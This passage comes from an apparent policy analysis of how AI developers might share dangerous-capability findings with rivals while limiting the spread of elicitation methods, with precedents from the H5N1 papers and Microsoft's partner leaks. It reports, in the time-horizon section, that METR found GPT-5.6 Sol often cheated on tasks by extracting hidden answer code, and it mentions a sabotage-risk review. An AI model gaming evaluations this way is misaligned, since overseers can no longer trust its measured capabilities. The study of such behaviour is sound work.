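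It does offer one idea that could apply to elicitation methods. Developers may share a specific weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A method also loses its value to rivals once they've developed equivalents, so a developer could give each redaction an expiry date. The date would have to depend on the method, because 12 months is longer than necessary for a scaffold that rivals will find within weeks, but possibly too short for a large set of expert-written examples.

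### Who checks a redaction

Only people who have seen the missing text can judge whether a redaction is justified. The simplest arrangement lets the developer decide what to redact and requires it to explain why. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, works this way. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets developers redact the documents they publish under the law where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

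The redaction clause doesn't assign anyone to check the justification. An investigator could later compare the retained copy with the public one, and the law separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law requires large developers to publish only summaries of their risk assessments and the results, so a developer that leaves its elicitation method out of the summary has no redaction to justify. The clause also covers only published documents, so it doesn't apply to a private warning to a rival.

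Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, sets rules for redacting the company's regular Risk Reports. Anthropic aims to keep redactions to a minimum and says it will disclose each one, usually with a brief reason. The grounds for redaction include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Under these terms, a heavily redacted report about a dangerous hacking ability wouldn't require outside review unless the model had also crossed the research threshold.

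Reviewers receive the full report, apart from anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They comment on four points:

- the general scope of the redactions;
- whether they agree with the stated reasons;
- whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and public transparency;
- whether the missing text matters to any of their disagreements with the report.

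In March 2026, METR applied the same four criteria to five redactions in Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer or users (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR largely accepted the labels, though it found that one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the public-safety label. It concluded that publishing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted text had little influence on METR's own conclusions.

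This result is encouraging for the checking procedure, but it is weak evidence about redacting elicitation methods. The report argued that a risk was low, and the five short passages are a small part of it. A threshold finding argues that a danger exists, and redacting the method may remove the best evidence for that. The criteria would also need a fifth point before anyone used them for warnings between rivals. They weigh the company's interests against openness to the public, but a reviewer concerned with spillover would ask how much the missing passage could help a competitor and whether the remaining text reveals it.

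A redaction may also hide weak evidence. Readers who see a blacked-out passage after a confident claim tend to assume that the passage supports the claim. Omitted material can mislead in the same way, as another part of Anthropic's reporting shows. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found no specific redactions to assess, but the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the company's threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher.

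Five of the 16 had at first given answers that suggested a higher chance. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a separate public document about its abilities and tests, and explained that it had followed up with them. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the summary was inaccurate. The lowest chance they could choose was also "less than 50%" within three months, which could mean 1% or 49%. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the survey.

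A reviewer who looked only at marked redactions would have missed all of this. The same problem affects elicitation. When a company doesn't say which scaffolds and training it used in an evaluation, as OpenAI didn't in the disclosures described earlier, the reader can't tell whether it was protecting the public, protecting a secret or hiding poor elicitation. A rival that receives a redacted warning should probably ask the sender for a list of what it left out entirely, as well as why it made the marked redactions.

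A developer may also redact to avoid embarrassment and give public safety as the reason. At least one company has published something embarrassing anyway. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an eleven-month gap in which filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those chats. One disclosure can't show how often companies hide such things, because outsiders don't see the cases that stay hidden.

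The reviewers depend on the company. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of its review of the section on automated research. Anthropic redacted nothing in the review, but METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, has been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports but observes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". A warning between two companies might have no reviewer unless they agree on one in advance. An outside evaluator that had seen the full report could confirm to the recipient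 that the missing parts don't weaken the finding, without revealing them.

### The bird-flu papers

Biologists faced a public dispute over redacted methods in 2011 and 2012. Two research groups had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for flu transmission in people. Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, submitted his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed both papers in autumn 2011. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) describes the board as an independent expert committee that advises the American government.

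In December 2011, the NSABB advised the authors to publish the news that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals but withhold the details someone would need to make such a virus, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012), an article explaining the advice, states that the aim was to prevent others from replicating the work. The board had heard from influenza and public-health experts and judged the potential harm greater than the benefits.

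The World Health Organization convened experts in February 2012, and the authors presented further data and revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, read the revisions, questioned the authors and received a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

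NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers didn't contain enough information for anyone to misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence suggested that knowing specific mutations could help health agencies monitor the virus in the wild. The majority also worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding useful public-health information, which could damage cooperation on pandemics.

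The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They thought his altered viruses did spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the original strain. They doubted that the benefits would arrive soon, because natural viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones and because existing surveillance couldn't detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. In April 2012 the Secretary of Health and Human Services accepted the board's recommendations, according to the list of official documents in NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*.

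Nobody published the redacted versions of the papers, so the reversal doesn't show that redaction had failed. Both the papers and the evidence changed between the board's two recommendations. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* noted that the board's first announcement of the vote didn't elaborate on the new evidence about benefits. Although the board now supported publishing more than it had in December, it still opposed publishing any extra information that would let someone build a virus with both dangerous properties.

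The episode shows how hard it is to judge what a method would enable. Eighteen experts read the same manuscript, questioned its author, and split two to one over whether it was dangerous. A developer deciding what to redact has to make a similar judgement about a competitor's private model and abilities, usually with less information and with a commercial interest in the answer. The board also noted that both groups had used well-known techniques. Withholding a technique that other specialists already know protects little, in virology or in AI scaffolding, though the particular result it produced may still be worth withholding.

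The scientists wanted to publish to the world, so the board feared that any malicious reader might use the papers. A developer warning two or three rivals can choose its readers and tell one company more than another. But many of the scientists who might have received the virus data wanted it for surveillance and vaccines, whereas a rival developer has a commercial reason to use an elicitation method.

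Both the majority and the dissenters wanted a secure way to give sensitive details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as health officials in countries where the virus circulated. The board wrote that the need for such a mechanism had "never been more apparent", but warned that the mechanism would raise complicated legal questions. It also thought reviewers should identify sensitive results early in a project. A developer could follow that advice by deciding before a test which parts of the method it would withhold, and whom a rival could ask if its own results were unclear. If it left these decisions until after a threshold finding, the rival would have to wait for the warning while the developer made them.

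## Sharing only a summary of the finding

A developer that can't safely redact its report may instead tell its rivals only what it found and how serious it is. This keeps the elicitation method secret, but the rivals have to take the finding on trust.

### The shortest useful notice

A summary should contain just enough for a rival to start work the same day. Here is an invented notice about a dangerous hacking ability:

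> Our evaluators found that one of our models can break into well-defended company networks without human help. We are about 85% confident in this result, and we class the capability as a severe danger under our safety framework. Other general-purpose models of similar ability that can run programs may have the same capability. We ask you to limit hacking-related use of any such model now, guard its files against theft, and tell us within 14 days what you tested and how hard you tried.

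| Item | What the recipient can do with it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Choose which uses to restrict and which specialists to call in | Where to look for the capability |
| Severity | Decide how much time and revenue to give up | How capable the discloser's model is |
| Kind of model affected | Choose which of its own models to test first | Part of the method, if the wording mentions a particular enhancement |
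| Confidence | Decide whether to act before its own tests finish | Very little |
| Urgency | Decide what other work to put off | Possibly the discloser's release date |
| Response requested | Start without waiting for a meeting | Part of the method, if the request is too specific |

The kind of model affected is the hardest item to word. The phrase "models that keep notes between sessions" would help a rival pick the right model to test, but it would also suggest that memory was the important part of the scaffold. Describing the models by their general ability, or by the computing used to train them, reveals less. The confidence figure also needs care, because the 85% in this notice is the chance that the discloser's own model has the capability. The chance that the rival's model has it is probably lower, and the discloser may not be able to estimate it.

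Even a refusal to answer can reveal something. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff that confirming they don't have access to something reveals information by exclusion. Developers that exchange notices would face the same problem, because if a company normally replies "nothing to report" and one month declines to comment, its rivals can guess that it has found something.

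### What a rival learns from the bare fact

A rival that learns a capability exists knows that work towards it can succeed. Suppose a project to build the capability would cost $10 million and be worth $30 million if it worked. A rival that gives it a 20% chance of success expects to lose $4 million (0.2 × 30 − 10), so it doesn't start. After reading the summary, it might raise its estimate to 80% and expect to gain $14 million. The project becomes worthwhile once the estimated chance passes one in three. A rival that had already put the chance at 70% would have started anyway and would learn much less from the summary.

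Some evidence suggests that a description alone can redirect effort. ARC Evals (now METR) tested GPT-4 before its release, and OpenAI described the tests in the model's system card in March 2023. Later that month, Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a program that lets GPT-4 work towards a goal over many steps. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* reports that the description of its tests had inspired him. The tests had found GPT-4 ineffective at surviving and copying itself without human help, so Richards was responding to what the evaluators had chosen to test rather than to a successful result. ARC Evals believes that someone would soon have built a similar program anyway, because LangChain had been developed earlier and independently.

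Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* distinguishes two ways that sharing this information speeds up progress. People who had underestimated models may invest more, and researchers who understand a model's weaknesses may work more effectively. He thinks most of the acceleration comes from the extra interest and investment. If so, a summary alone can cause much of the acceleration, and withholding the method helps less than it seems. But Christiano was mainly considering public release. A frontier developer is already investing about as fast as it can, so a summary may only lead it to move people between projects.

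### OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1

People often cite the first reasoning models as a case of rivals copying a result after hearing that it was possible. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November, and released the finished R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview.

OpenAI had published test scores and a few samples of the model's reasoning. It had also explained that it used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to reason. But it hid the full reasoning from customers, partly for competitive reasons, and didn't publish the training method. Of the six levels, rivals received levels 1 to 3 and a sentence or two of level 5.

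DeepSeek had started much of the work before then. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it published a mathematics model called DeepSeekMath and a new training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm rewards each answer according to how it compares with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right, training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in those two. The algorithm needs less computing than older ones, which use a second model to predict how good an answer will be. In August 2024 DeepSeek used the same algorithm to train a model that writes mathematical proofs, with a proof-checking program to test them. It used the algorithm again to train R1 from a new general-purpose model that it released in December.

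The short interval between the two releases therefore doesn't prove that the announcement caused the replication. To know how much time it saved, one would need to know when DeepSeek would have released R1 if OpenAI had kept quiet. The announcement saved four months if that date was May 2025 but nothing if it was January 2025, and the interval would be the same in both cases.

The two companies could also have arrived close together because they had the same starting points. Both could read the published research on step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning of this kind works only when a model already gets some answers right, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with their locked models. By 2024, several developers had models good enough at mathematics to begin. It is also unclear when the news first got out, because press reports about a reasoning project at OpenAI, first called Q* and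 later Strawberry, had circulated since November 2023.

Still, the announcement probably made some difference. DeepSeek compared R1 with o1 throughout its technical paper and credited OpenAI as the first to improve results by lengthening a model's reasoning. At the very least, o1 gave DeepSeek a score to aim for and a good reason to put more computing power into a line of research it was already pursuing.

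### Why a rival may not believe the notice

The recipient knows that a company benefits when its competitors slow down, and that a false warning is easy to send. It can't check a summary as it could check a report, so it may well suspect that the warning is a tactic to delay it, particularly if the notice arrives a month before its own product launch.

The discloser can make its warning more believable by first delaying its own release and restricting its own customers, because a false warning would then cost it money. These steps could be worth taking, since a summary that persuades nobody can do net harm. In the earlier example, where the rival would reach the capability unaided in month 9, sharing the summary is worse than staying silent if the chance of a pause is below 25%.

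Honest summaries can also mislead. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours |
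| Leave those runs out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The 95% confidence interval around the middle figure runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A one-line notice could give any of the three numbers without being false. A rival that later learned of the other two would trust the next notice less, so a notice that includes a score should also explain how the evaluators counted doubtful runs.

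### How a weak test misses the capability

The rival may believe the warning, test its own model, and still reach the wrong answer. Suppose the dangerous skill were bug repair, and the discloser had set its threshold at 140 repairs out of 200 with ten attempts at each bug. The rival's model has a 15% chance of repairing any given bug on each attempt. The notice doesn't mention attempts, so the rival allows one:

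200 × 0.15 = 30 repairs

It reports that its model is nowhere near the threshold. With ten attempts, the expected result would have been:

200 × (1 − 0.85^10) ≈ 161 repairs

The model was over the threshold all along. The second figure is somewhat optimistic, partly because it treats all the bugs as equally hard. Adding the words "ten attempts per task" to the notice could have prevented the mistake, and the rival would have learned almost nothing about the method from them.

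The discloser also has to decide how much a negative reply should reassure it. Suppose it thought there was an even chance that the rival's model had the capability, and suppose the rival's test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches a real capability 30% of the time, the chance that the model has the capability after a negative result is:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%

| Chance that the test catches a real capability | Remaining chance after a negative result |
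|---|---|
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

A weak test that finds nothing barely changes the odds that a model has the capability. The invented notice therefore includes a question about how hard rivals tried, because "We found nothing" could mean that two people spent an afternoon on it or that ten people spent a month.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a restrictive scaffold can cause the same error. A small example comes from 2023, when ARC Evals published results for four agents on 12 computer tasks. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes an outsider's attempt to repeat the work with a home-made agent, also built on GPT-4. The new agent completed every task that ARC Evals' agents had completed. It also created a Bitcoin wallet, which they had failed to do, and got partway through counting the dogs in a picture. But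 it made less progress than one of ARC Evals' agents at installing a language model on a rented server. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the set-ups differed and the outsider didn't attempt three of the tasks. But anyone who relied on a single agent would have missed something that another could do.

### Sharing the test tasks

A rival that receives the discloser's tasks no longer has to guess what the discloser meant by a phrase such as "well-defended company networks". The two companies can compare scores on the same tasks, and the discloser can still keep its prompts, scaffold and training examples private.

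The outsider wrote an agent that roughly matched ARC Evals' results, working from published descriptions of the tasks and agents without the agents' code. This supports sharing tasks so that others can check a finding, but it also suggests that withholding a simple scaffold protects very little. The experiment wouldn't be a good guide to a finding that depended on expert-written training examples, because a rival with only the tasks could easily test too weakly again.

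The main drawback is that a developer can train on whatever it receives. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* says that METR's published documentation describes each task in HCAST, the task set METR uses for much of its time-horizon measurement. By the post's count, METR had only six samples between two and four hours long for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly from hacking contests. A company that trained on such contests could therefore lengthen its model's measured time horizon without improving much else. The post offers no evidence that any company has done this.

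A company that trains on tasks that test for a dangerous capability, or uses them to search for a scaffold, may acquire the capability itself, whereas the harm with an ordinary benchmark is a misleading score.

A discloser can reduce this risk by sharing a random half of its tasks and leaving the rest with an outside evaluator. If the rival's next model solves 90% of the shared half and 60% of the other, the rival has probably trained on the shared tasks. This check detects the training only after it has happened, so it doesn't stop a rival that is willing to be caught.

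### An outside evaluator's word

An outside evaluator could vouch for the summary without revealing the method, as with a redacted report. This would give the rival a second opinion from someone with less to gain.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what access an evaluator can get. OpenAI provided a version without the usual safeguards, access to the model's unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold for outside assessors. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood informally that the teams were checking for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also relied partly on test scores supplied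 by OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

A rival would therefore want to know whether the discloser could have stopped the evaluator from disagreeing. METR has disagreed publicly before, writing in its review of Anthropic's section on automated research that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Besides vouching, an evaluator could apply the discloser's method to the rival's model and tell the rival only the result, which would directly address the false-negative problem. METR's *Featured Research* lists work in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, so some evaluators already have the necessary relationships. If the rival's model is open-weight, an evaluator doesn't need the rival's help. METR tested DeepSeek-R1 with no company involvement and published the results in March 2025, though by then the model had been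 available to download for more than six weeks.

If the evaluator reaches a rival's closed model over the internet, every prompt passes through the rival's servers, and the rival could read the method in its logs. To prevent this, the companies would have to agree that the rival keeps no record, or run the model on computers that neither of them controls. If the method includes fine-tuning, the training examples need the same protection.

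An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also a more attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

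### Developers testing one another's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct arrangement in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests could run.

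The exercise is a useful precedent for giving a rival access to models, but its tests mainly examined behaviour, such as whether a model would cooperate with misuse, flatter users or invent facts, rather than the limits of what a model could do. All the models tested were already on sale. OpenAI also cautioned that the comparison was not like for like, because each company knew its own models much better than the other's. A tester unfamiliar with a model is more likely to miss some of what it can do, so cross-testing for dangerous capabilities could also produce false negatives.

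After a threshold finding, the discloser would be the natural choice to test the rival's model because it already has a method that works. It could run the test without handing over the method, although the rival's logs could still reveal it. The rival would have to let a competitor measure a model that might still be unreleased, and it is unlikely to agree if it suspects the warning is a tactic. In that case, it would probably prefer an outside evaluator, even one that knows the method less well.

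### What METR withholds and publishes

In August 2023 ARC Evals, now called METR, reported on whether agents built from GPT-4 and Claude could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. It published the tasks and results but withheld the agents' code, complete transcripts of their runs and more detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses.

ARC Evals shared only a summary because some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns, even though it thought fuller publication would reduce risk overall and that most stakeholders would approve. It also planned to share some of the private material with AI companies and policymakers. Like the Frontier Model Forum's second tier, limiting the material to these groups guards against misuse by the public but not against spillover between developers.

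The caution was temporary, and by December 2023 *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) had added the agents' prompts and links to full transcripts.

METR now publishes much more than it used to. Its agents are public, it eventually releases much of its methodology, tasks and infrastructure, and it gives success rates for each task on its time-horizon page. It still withholds some material. Lucas Sato of METR said it had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI from its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, but that none of this affected its conclusions.

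METR guards information about unreleased models much more closely. Under the confidentiality policy it described in February 2026, only the researchers directly involved may know which company made a model, what it can do and when METR is testing it. They refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. For each evaluation, they also make a copy of METR's public agents that only they can open.

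METR will publish a scaffold it built itself, but it treats the existence of a capability in an unreleased model as one of its most sensitive secrets, because that information belongs to the developer. A summary notice requires nearly the reverse, since it discloses the capability and withholds the method used to elicit it. A developer that wants METR to confirm a warning to a rival would first have to release METR from its duty of confidentiality. If METR's own agent elicited the capability, the developer should also check how much of the method is already public.

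## Restricting what rivals may do with shared details

Because a rival can't repeat a test from a summary, the developer could share the details and have the rival promise to use them only for safety. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already have an agreement with terms of this kind. They are members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body whose tiers for reporting biological tests appeared earlier.

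### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All the members had signed by March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's refusals.
- Threats are attempts to steal or tamper with a model. Members can share what they know about the attackers and their techniques.
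- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

A threshold finding clearly belongs in the last category, but the elicitation method behind it may not. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, includes "information and artifacts" related to jailbreaks among its examples, but only information about capabilities. That wording suggests that members don't expect to exchange the files at level 6, though the examples don't limit what they can exchange.

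Under the terms in the Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), recipients may apply what they learn only to nine "covered uses". Five are mostly defensive: detecting threats, planning for incidents, strengthening safeguards, monitoring systems and writing internal safety guidance. The other four could also make a model more capable.

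| Covered use | Limit in the brief | How it could raise capability |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Only to identify and reduce safety and security risks | The rival has to elicit the capability to measure it, and the test gives it a target |
| Safe development of models | Only safety-specific practices, including synthetic data for fine-tuning to fix known safety gaps | Examples that teach a model to recognise an attack may also teach it how the attack works |
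| Safety research | Must promote responsible development and enable independent evaluations | Better elicitation makes for better evaluations, so research on it could qualify |
| Vulnerability assessments | Only flaws in the company's own systems | A model tuned to find one company's flaws can probably find another's |

In the bug-repair example, the rival might learn that the discloser fine-tuned its model on past repairs, each with an engineer's notes on the cause of the bug. It could write similar examples and fine-tune a copy of its own model to see whether the copy also crosses the threshold. This is an evaluation, so the terms seem to allow it. Selling the fine-tuned copy would presumably break them. But suppose the rival's engineers notice that the notes helped much more than extra examples did, and annotate all their training data next time. It is unclear whether that counts as using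 the shared information.

The Forum reports that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Its examples include collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols, and test datasets for prompts that could have harmless or harmful uses. None of the examples is a warning about a dangerous capability, and the Forum gives no figures. It hasn't published the agreement, so outsiders can't check how it defines a safety purpose, whether it covers methods that a recipient derives from shared details, or what happens to a member that breaks it. In its public accounts, the Forum mentions protections for intellectual property and compliance with competition law, but not audits, access logs or penalties.

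The agreement's terms don't appear to have changed since October 2026. The May brief is still the latest statement about the agreement in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, but the scale doesn't affect the terms. The Forum does intend to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership.

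Two other initiatives could eventually matter more. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modeled on FINRA, the private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. If it had similar powers, it could inspect its members' compliance. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also promised to provide early warnings under an international declaration called the Paris call. Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, and it was not clear how anyone would enforce the promises.

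### Why misuse is hard to prove

Staff can't unlearn a technique when a test ends, even if their company deletes the files. An engineer who has seen it work will probably think of it again when a similar problem comes up, perhaps without remembering where the idea came from.

The rival's later progress is poor evidence too, because its models would have improved anyway. Suppose the discloser thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival will misuse the method. If it does, there is a 90% chance that its next model will make a large jump. If it doesn't, ordinary progress still gives a 60% chance of the same jump. After seeing the jump, the discloser should put the chance of misuse at:

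(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

The jump has raised its suspicion by only seven points. Any accused company could also say it found the method independently, which would be believable for most scaffolds.

### Clean teams, access logs and audits

Companies planning a merger have a similar problem. They remain competitors until the deal closes, so competition law limits what they may tell each other about prices, customers and costs. But the buyer needs some of this information to value the other business and plan how to combine the two. The usual solution is a clean team, a small group of outside advisers and employees who have no part in pricing or sales. The team reads the sensitive files in a separate data room and gives executives only combined or less precise results, after lawyers have checked them. Its members may also agree to stay out of certain jobs for some months if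 the deal collapses.

A rival could restrict an elicitation method to a few evaluators who don't train its models and who work on computers the rest of the company can't reach. They would run the method on the rival's model, report whether the model crossed the threshold and how urgently it needs safeguards, and then delete any fine-tuned copy. Executives would learn enough to decide whether to pause without seeing the prompts or training examples. This resembles testing by an outside evaluator, except that the testers already know the model.

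A team kept separate from the rival's training work would probably leak more than a merger team does. The prices a merger team sees go out of date within months, whereas a good way of writing training examples may stay useful for longer. The people best at eliciting a capability are also the people a training team most wants to hire, so keeping them off that team deprives it of skilled staff. A sensible period of separation is the time the rival would have needed to develop the method itself. In the earlier example that was eight months, and a longer ban would restrict employees while protecting very little.

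Access logs record who opened which file and when. They could show that a clean-team member copied the training examples the day before joining the training team, but not what that person told colleagues in conversation.

An auditor could search the rival's training data and scaffold code for the shared material. The developer that shared it could make this easier by putting slightly different markers in each recipient's copy. These markers reveal only direct copying, so they wouldn't expose someone who writes new examples in the same style. The rival would also want a neutral auditor, because it would have to open some of its most valuable files to them.

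An auditor also needs to know what the rival could do before it read the warning. The rival could give the auditor a sealed, dated record of its methods before reading the warning. In a later dispute, the auditor could check whether the record included the disputed method. This would protect an honest rival from false accusations, and neither company would have to describe its methods to the other. The record wouldn't settle the dispute if the rival had found the method independently after the warning arrived.

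### Making access depend on contribution

Companies can also enforce the terms by cutting off anyone who breaks them. Under the reciprocity rule from Kolt and colleagues, only contributors receive information, so a group that uses it could treat misuse as grounds for exclusion too. The threat works if:

chance of being caught × value of future information > gain from misuse

Suppose misusing shared details would save a rival four months of work, but getting caught would lose it future information from the group worth ten months. The rival should keep its promise if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 40%. A chance that high may be optimistic when most misuse leaves no trace.

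The rule is weakest when one developer is far ahead. The leader's warnings might save each of the others four months, while their contributions save it a week. The leader loses most of four months' lead with every exchange and risks little by leaving. The others can hardly exclude it, because they would lose their best source. The threat of exclusion also won't deter the leader from misusing anything useful it receives. Even if misuse is certain to be detected, exclusion won't deter it when misuse would save four months and future information would save only three.

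The group could reduce the imbalance by giving each company only the level of detail it contributes, so that a company receives fine-tuning methods only if it has offered some of its own. A follower with nothing comparable to offer would get only the summary. This would reduce spillover but withhold the methods from some of the companies that most need help with testing.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest a kind of bond, which developers would pay before joining and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. It could give a leading developer a reason to stay. The group could extend the bond to cover misuse of shared details, although it would still need proof before keeping anyone's money.

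### Microsoft's Active Protections Program

Software security provides some evidence about whether companies keep promises like these. Through its Active Protections Program, Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws in its products so they can protect customers sooner. These companies sign a non-disclosure agreement.

In March 2012, code for exploiting a flaw in Windows became public. Microsoft (2012) acknowledged that it had given partners details of the flaw before releasing its security bulletin. The researcher who found the flaw had given his work to the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys such discoveries, and the initiative denied leaking it. SecurityWeek reported that the public code contained markers used by Microsoft's own security team, which suggested a leak from the partner programme.

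In May 2012, Microsoft announced that a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had breached their agreement (Wee, 2012). Microsoft removed the company from the programme and tightened its controls. It wouldn't explain how it had traced the leak or exactly what DPTech had done, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. The breach is therefore Microsoft's own finding, and the public has never seen the evidence.

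The case from 2025 is much less certain. Attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, as early as 7 July. Microsoft linked the attacks to two Chinese hacking groups, according to The Hacker News' *Ongoing SharePoint Exploits* (2025). The first attempts came hours after some partners received details of the flaws, if MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* has the timing right. The timing looks suspicious, but a researcher had demonstrated the main flaw at a hacking contest in May, so the partners weren't the only possible source. Identifying the attackers also doesn't show where they learned of the flaws.

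Microsoft changed the programme anyway, and reportedly stopped giving working exploit code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. Those partners now get only a general written description (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). Windows Central reports that they receive it at the same time as the security patch, so they also lose their head start. A Microsoft spokesman said the company continually reviews participants, removes those that break their contracts, and takes other precautions that it keeps confidential.

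In 2012 Microsoft responded by removing one partner and strengthening its controls. In 2025 it reduced what a whole group of partners received, without publicly showing that any of them had broken a promise. A developer sharing an elicitation method might well likewise send less detail to companies whose promises it can't check.

The programme probably makes enforcement look easier than it would be between AI developers. Leaked exploit code appears online and victims notice attacks, but a rival that quietly uses a method in its own training runs leaves no comparable evidence. Microsoft can also repair the flaw, which reduces the harm a leak does to customers who install the update, whereas a developer can't patch its rival's model to stop the method from working.

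### How competition law applies

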